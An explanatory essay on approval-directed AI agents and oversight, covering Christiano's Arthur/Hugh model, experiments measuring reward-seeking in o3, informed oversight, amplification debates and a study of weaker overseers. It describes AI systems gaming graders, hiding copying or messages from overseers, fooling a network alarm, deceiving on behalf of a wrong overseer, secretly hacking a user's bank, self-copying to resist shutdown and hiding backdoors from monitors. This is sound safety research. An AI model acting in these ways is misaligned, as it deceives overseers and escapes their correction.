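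- Arthur, when Hugh rates by consequences: choose the a that maximizes E_A[E_H[U | a]].
- A goal-directed agent that shares Hugh's aims: choose the a that maximizes E_A[U | a].

Suppose Arthur runs a company's servers and could copy himself to a second site. He foresees that this would save Hugh's project from a breakdown in ten years, but Hugh would not see this even after hours of thought. The goal-directed agent would make the copy, but Arthur would not, because he expects Hugh to give it a low rating. If Hugh would work out the benefit, Arthur would make the copy too, even though he has no interest of his own in the project.

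Arthur's foresight comes from Hugh, so it reaches only as far as Hugh's, and Hugh can also weigh drawbacks, such as two copies of Arthur being harder to switch off than one. Arthur follows a long-range plan only while Hugh agrees with it, since each new action gets a new rating. A goal-directed agent that made a copy of itself for its own reasons would still want to keep the copy after Hugh changed his mind. Christiano wrote that approval-directed systems inherit their stability from their overseers, so Arthur would resist changes to how he makes decisions only if Hugh would approve of his resisting.

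The difference disappears if Hugh rates with hindsight, which Christiano lists among the resources a hypothetical Hugh might have. His rating then equals U for the actual outcome, and both formulas select the same action. Arthur gets credit for consequences that only he foresaw, so he has a reason to plan for them. Reward hacking returned in the MONA experiments for the same reason when approval was based on results. The two formulas also agree if Hugh knows everything Arthur knows and draws the same conclusions from it, because averaging Hugh's estimate over what Arthur doesn't know then gives Arthur's own estimate. Successful informed oversight would therefore make Arthur choose as a goal-directed agent with Hugh's aims would. The remaining protection is Hugh's ability to understand the plan and withdraw his approval.

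The goals an agent takes on from its overseer are most dangerous when the overseer is the wrong one. Christiano considered a case in which designers accidentally specify some other intelligence instead of Hugh, the intended overseer. If that other overseer were rational, it would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice the bug, fix it, and end the other overseer's influence. Arthur, the agent, would then deceive Hugh on the other overseer's behalf. Christiano thought this unlikely because a botched description of Hugh would probably not describe anything as intelligent as a person. His argument is weaker if AI systems rate the agent's actions, because then an intelligent overseer other than Hugh is already in place.

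### What training on approval selects for

In the 2014 essay, Christiano doubted that developers could get an approval-directed agent from a black-box search, which tries many possible agents and keeps those that behave well. He noted that there is little data on approval. The developers would also have no control over the agent's inner workings, and he expected the search to optimize these for pursuing one goal, a high score on the search's measure of approval-directedness. And an agent that earned high approval in tests need not seek approval elsewhere, just as natural selection produced people who don't reliably maximize their number of descendants. He added that the shortage of data, and especially the failure to generalize, would also be problems for anyone trying to build an agent with a particular goal.

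He later withdrew the section's conclusions in an added note. He wrote that approval-directed agents could probably come from powerful black-box search or gradient descent, and that his main priority was "either handling this setting or else understanding exactly what the obstruction is". In the note he looked ahead to publishing the work by the end of 2016, so he had changed his mind well before the repost. He did not answer the comparison with natural selection there, and calling the setting his main priority suggests he considered the problem open.

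Training can reward only what an agent does, so an agent that wants Hugh's approval, one that wants to be honest, and one that plays along to protect some other aim may all earn the same ratings. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts a trained system's likely motives from how well the resulting behaviour scores and how likely each motive was at the start. A motive other than approval need not be sinister. In a story that Turner endorsed as a fair picture of his view, an agent receives a reward of 1 for human approval and 0 otherwise. Partway through training, rewards have strengthened its honest ways of thinking, so it comes to care about honesty and later passes up dishonest actions that it knows would be rewarded.

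*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests how traits spread when they are not part of the reward. It uses the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its association with reproductive success. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, the process that scores them. If those answers average a reward of 0.8 and the rest 0.6, and training multiplies each kind in proportion to its reward, the share rises to 0.16 / 0.64, or 25 percent, after one round. The equation closely matched the rise of a trait in simulated training where the trait was tied to the quality of actions but was not part of the reward. A trait could not spread if no answer displayed it, however useful it would have been.

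Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In this model, an AI system can solve each task either with a task-specific skill or by reasoning about what the grader will reward. If reasoning about the grader carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, and gives an advantage on average, each added environment strengthens that habit across all tasks.

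The toy model assumes that learning to solve tasks directly does nothing to improve solutions found by thinking about the grader. Its author calls this assumption probably unrealistic. One commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and is not reward-seeking. If the hypothesis holds for approval training, varied training would help spread the habit of asking what the overseer would approve of, which is roughly what Christiano wanted. But an agent that seeks approval to protect another aim has the same habit, and nothing in the toy model favours sincere approval-seeking over this kind.

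In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) directly measured reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For example, one copy of a model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the developer's leadership prefers single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The difference between the copies' code shows whose preference the model follows. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. They checked the method on three models, trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively, and it correctly identified whom each model was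 trained to please.

They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more on average than earlier ones did. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and finishing a task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A separate model trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training.

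This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about the grader's verdict than about what its developers want, but it is not evidence of a hidden long-range goal. As Højmark and colleagues say, their measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. If the grader no longer had power over the model, only the first kind of model would still care about the grader's approval. The experiments also used an automatic code scorer rather than a person who considers each action at length, and the results cover coding tasks in versions of o3 that had no safety training.

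The effect may also depend on the model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. This failed replication is evidence against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking, though it doesn't overturn the o3 result, which came from a different model.

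## How far safety depends on the overseer's competence

An agent that wants only its overseer's considered approval can still act badly if the overseer approves of bad actions. Christiano admitted from the start that the agent's performance is limited by its own ability or its overseer's, whichever is weaker. In his Arbital essay on act-based agents, he wrote that such agents "only have as much foresight as the user", and that users therefore need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems.

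He thought this less demanding than it sounds. Users can leave the judging to people they trust, such as a company's engineers, and he thought it was fine for a person to take a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in a few seconds. He meant the arrangement to last at most until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable, and he saw little reason to plan further ahead.

Christiano argued in his original essay on Arbital that a weak overseer makes an agent less useful but not dangerous. If the agent, Arthur, is smarter than his overseer, Hugh, expects, he wrote, the only problem is that Arthur can't put all his intelligence into excellent plans, a problem that trial and error can fix. This assumes that Hugh's ignorance only makes him reject good actions. But it can also make him approve bad ones, with no limit on how bad they are, and a smarter Arthur will find more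 of them.

### When ratings can be trusted

Let V be the real worth of an action, K_A what Arthur knows when he chooses it, and K_H what Hugh knows when he rates it. If Hugh is honest and reasons well, his rating is his best estimate of V:

- Hugh's rating: R = E[V | K_H].
- Arthur's estimate of that rating: E[R | K_A] = E[E[V | K_H] | K_A].
- If Hugh knows everything relevant that Arthur knows: E[R | K_A] = E[V | K_A].

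The last line follows from the law of iterated expectations. If someone knows everything you know and more, your best guess at their estimate is your own estimate. Suppose a working repair is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and Arthur thinks a repair has a 70 percent chance of working. Hugh will know whether it works, so Arthur expects a rating of 0.7, the same as his own estimate of the repair's value. He can therefore pursue high ratings and good actions at the same time.

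*Informed oversight*, an article on how to let an overseer know what the agent knows, states the same condition. It points out that even a smarter overseer may fail to meet it, because while choosing an action the agent may have thoughts that the overseer never has. The derivation also needs Hugh to draw the right conclusions from what he knows. Full information won't necessarily remove a bias, though Christiano hoped that a smart overseer could avoid being fooled if he was told exactly how an action exploited his bias.

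Christiano's example of the condition failing is an AI, Arthur, asked to draw an original picture. Suppose Arthur can draw an original that is worth 0.6 and that Hugh, the overseer, would rate at 0.6. Arthur can also copy an existing picture with some changes. The copy is worth 0, but it would be worth 0.9 if it were original, and Hugh thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that it was copied. Hugh therefore rates it at 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so Arthur submits the copy. Hugh may be unable to tell that the picture was copied even if he is much smarter than Arthur, because Arthur needs to look at only one picture to copy it, while Hugh would have to compare the result with every existing picture.

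Hugh's average of 0.855 would be right if one in twenty pictures like this really were a copy. But Arthur knows which pictures he copied, and once he learns how highly Hugh rates copies, nearly all pictures like this will be copies. Hugh could respond by becoming more suspicious. Arthur has no reason to copy once Hugh thinks the chance of a copy is above one in three, since 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. But Hugh would then also give less than 0.6 to a real original worth 0.9 that he couldn't tell from a copy, so Arthur would have no reason to draw anything better than the safe picture.

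Transparency changes the result by adding to what Hugh knows. If Hugh can see which painting Arthur was looking at, he gives the copy 0, and Arthur draws an original picture instead. Christiano thought this might be straightforward if Hugh can directly see the system attending to a particular painting. It is much harder if the system memorized the painting during training and never looks at it again. He suggested also training the agent to explain its actions, for instance by pointing out similarities between its picture and those it had trained on. But an honest explanation would lower the copy's rating from 0.855 to 0, so an agent trained to get high ratings has a reason to leave the similarity out. Christiano acknowledged this conflict and wrote that training an agent both to get high ratings and to explain its actions honestly would take a new approach.

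Some actions are also easier to explain than others. In one example from *Informed oversight*, an agent fills in part of a Sudoku puzzle, and the overseer can't tell whether those numbers belong to a full solution. A commenter noted that the agent can prove they do by showing the rest of its solution, and that it is easy to give the agent an incentive to do so. In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. The commenter saw how an agent could prove that a picture contains a message, but saw no short proof that it contains none, and an agent that hid a message has no incentive to reveal it. Most real decisions have arguments on both sides, so the overseer needs a way to get the arguments against an action from a system that is trying to get it approved.

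### Actions the overseer does not understand

Wei Dai asked Christiano why Hugh couldn't simply give a low rating to any action whose rationale he didn't understand. This would limit the agent to Hugh's level, but amplification could raise that level later.

Christiano replied that some actions work well although it is very hard to discover why, and he thought it plausible that people rely heavily on regularities of this kind. An agent whose overseer rejected whatever he didn't understand could never take such actions. Amplification might eventually help the overseer understand one of them, but by then the agent could take more sophisticated ones that he still couldn't understand. Developers who accepted this restriction would fall behind those who didn't. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator in a certain way and defends the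 design with an argument about physics that the user can't understand. The user can approve it and see what happens, or refuse and end up "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

Dai argued that Hugh doesn't have to be able to state a reason for approving an action, because he can see that it works and approve of it for that. Christiano agreed that "things like this have worked before" is too important a kind of reasoning to give up, but he said that relying on it brings the danger back, even if Hugh rates each action without waiting to see its results.

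His example was an agent that defends a computer network. Suppose the network faces 100 attacks a month. One configuration stops 80 of them, and an alarm reports the other 20. Another stops none and keeps the alarm from going off. Hugh's records show 20 successful attacks under the first and none under the second, so he prefers configurations like the second. Watching the traffic may not correct him, because he could see every bit that crosses the network and still not understand what it does.

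Dai then pointed out that a person working alone could make the same mistake. Someone with an imperfect alarm who tried many ways of protecting his network might happen on one that fooled the alarm, and then use it more. Christiano had earlier said that a person who makes his own sophisticated decisions understands why they work, unless he is unlucky or runs a very powerful search. Dai replied that a person who trusts whatever has worked before doesn't always understand why it works.

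Dai is right that the problem is not limited to approval-directed agents, but they make it worse because training can search through far more configurations than a person would try, and because the agent may know that the alarm has stopped working while Hugh believes that the attacks have stopped. Refusing unfamiliar actions would prevent this but make the agent much less useful. Informed oversight, if anyone could achieve it, would prevent it with less loss of usefulness, because Hugh would learn what the agent knew about the alarm.

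Gradient descent gives the agent many abilities that nobody writes down. The overseer can study the same data and look for the same patterns, but Christiano thought it "very non-obvious" how to guarantee that the overseer would find everything the agent had learned. He was less worried about the cost of a thorough overseer. He wrote that developers can afford one that is ten times as expensive to run as the agent if they need its ratings for fewer than a tenth of the agent's decisions.

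### A program that does something extra

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky described a related difficulty, the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run each candidate on scrambled cubes, count its moves and reward the AI that wrote it accordingly. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory to make it emit mobile-phone signals, and no test of cube-solving would reveal this. Checking that a program does X is much easier than checking that it wasn't designed to do anything besides X.

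He expected this to favour careless developers, who can train on the test score immediately, while careful ones have to solve new problems before they can trust the result. He thought it very plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a careful project.

The problem applies to approval-directed agents no matter how developers obtain the overseer. If Hugh rates programs only by how well they solve the cube, a program that also sends signals gets the same rating as one that doesn't. Arthur gains nothing by adding the signals, so he will add them only if something else in him favours them. Christiano made a similar distinction in his reply, writing that this sort of training optimizes the agent only for X but may produce an agent that itself optimizes for something else.

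Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because its output would have only the properties that the person's output has. Christiano didn't think perfect imitation was plausible, and Yudkowsky thought it would take a superintelligence. Yudkowsky added that an imitation that is only good enough to pass for human offers no protection against anything a human can't detect.

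Christiano hoped to solve the problem in two steps. The first is informed oversight, perhaps with the help of a second network that shares the agent's weights and explains what the agent is doing. A smarter overseer would then notice when the agent had chosen an action for a hidden purpose. In the second step, researchers would search for situations in which the agent was especially likely to do harm, prove that it wouldn't, or learn enough about its internal workings to see why it wouldn't. This matters because good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. He called both steps hard, but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if someone convinced him that one of them was impossible.

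### Whether amplification can supply the overseer

Christiano's first step needs an overseer smarter than the agent, and he hoped to get one through amplification. Yudkowsky doubted that the amplified group would understand enough to judge anything. Christiano had described people who each live for one day and route messages to one another, none of whom sees the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man in a room who knows no Chinese but can produce Chinese conversation by following written rules.

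Yudkowsky proposed testing whether the group could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. Each member starts the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it. He couldn't see how they would invent the method except by blindly operating a larger machine that understood it. Their good intentions would then make no difference, because none of them could tell whether the machine was using the method for good or ill. Similarly, the man in Searle's Chinese room can't use the room's Chinese to order the food he likes.

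Christiano replied that a system goes wrong because specific pressures inside it optimize for the wrong thing. He planned to start with weak agents that did no problematic optimization, combine them into more capable ones without introducing any, and repeat the process. If this works, nobody has to understand the whole system. The overseer must still be competent enough to recognize problematic optimization when it appears, including a search for whatever wins the members' approval, but this is a narrower task than judging every result.

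Yudkowsky also thought that amplification lacked an outside check. AlphaGo improves by searching ahead from a position and then training its network to predict what the search found, and the rules of Go always determine who won. He contrasted this with an imagined network that repeatedly revises its own evaluation of a Go position without any information about wins and losses. At some point it would stop improving, and it would have no way to detect this. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't regard this as a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

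Protecting the people in the group creates another difficulty. A long message could mislead or manipulate its reader, so Christiano proposed showing each person only small pieces of a task. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argued that this protects the overseer by taking away knowledge he needs. A translator knows far more about a language than she can put into words, and she can't use much of that knowledge if she sees one fragment at a time, without its context. Christiano had conceded this, and described the result as an "impoverished overseer" who could answer only the billion most common queries.

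Dai thought the loss would extend to corrigibility, by which he meant being helpful to users and keeping them in control. Working out what a person really wants takes background knowledge of people and a sense of how to balance a request against the person's other values. Nobody can write much of this down. An overseer who works only on small pieces of a task would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities without realizing it. The system could try to learn what it lacked by consulting other people, but it would face the same choice about how much of a task to show them. Large pieces may corrupt them, so that the system learns from corrupted answers, and it won't learn enough if the pieces are small.

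In Dai's example, a user asks the system to make some money, and it secretly hacks into his bank because it doesn't know he would object. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, and that it would be a failure of corrigibility if the system hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise stop it. He expected a competent agent to avoid the mistake, and thought an agent that made it could still be corrected.

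Christiano hoped to find a small core of reasoning that would never work against users as it was amplified, and would get better at modelling them and noticing ambiguity. He did not expect it to be good at understanding users from the start. Dai decided that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and added a note to the post saying that they used the word differently. Christiano took some of the blame for writing unclearly, and called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work.

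The correction removes Dai's conclusion that such a system couldn't safely learn to keep its users in control, at least in Christiano's sense of the phrase, but leaves his point about lost knowledge intact. Dai went on to argue that an AI with a poor understanding of its user must either refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant would. Christiano disagreed that such an AI would necessarily be more dangerous, because understanding the user is only one of many things that make an assistant safe. But if the impoverished overseer gives a high rating to hacking the bank, an approval-directed agent will hack it, and its good intentions won't help the user.

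A commenter on the post suggested that there might be a trade-off in how much information each person sees. Showing people a lot could make the system competent but open to corruption. Very little information could keep its intentions sound but leave it incompetent, and the commenter did not know whether any amount in between would make it both competent and safe enough. Dai and Christiano both wanted experiments on breaking tasks into pieces to help settle the question.

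### An experiment with weaker overseers

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues studied how well oversight works when the overseer is less capable than the model it oversees. They had language models of different ability play four games in which one side acted as overseer and the other tried to get past it. In one game, a model hid a backdoor in a program and the overseer tried to detect it. The others were a debate, a wargame and a version of the party game Mafia. The researchers scored the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten points out of eleven. They also worked out how success in each game depends on a model's general ability.

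They used these results to calculate how well a chain of overseers would do. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. This closely resembles Christiano's suggestion that Arthur could oversee his more powerful successor. For a system 400 points above the first overseer, the chance of success was 51.7 percent in the debate game, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent with the backdoors and 9.4 percent in the wargame. The chances fell further for stronger systems.

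These figures come from a model fitted to the games, and the stronger side was trying to win, which an approval-directed agent need not do. They also describe an overseer weaker than the agent, whereas Christiano planned to keep the overseer ahead. Even so, they are evidence against the hope that an overseer only has to be nearly as capable as the agent. They also suggest that the form of oversight matters a good deal. Debate did best, and it is the only one of the four games in which the overseer's side can argue openly against a false answer, but the games differ in too many ways to show that this was the reason.
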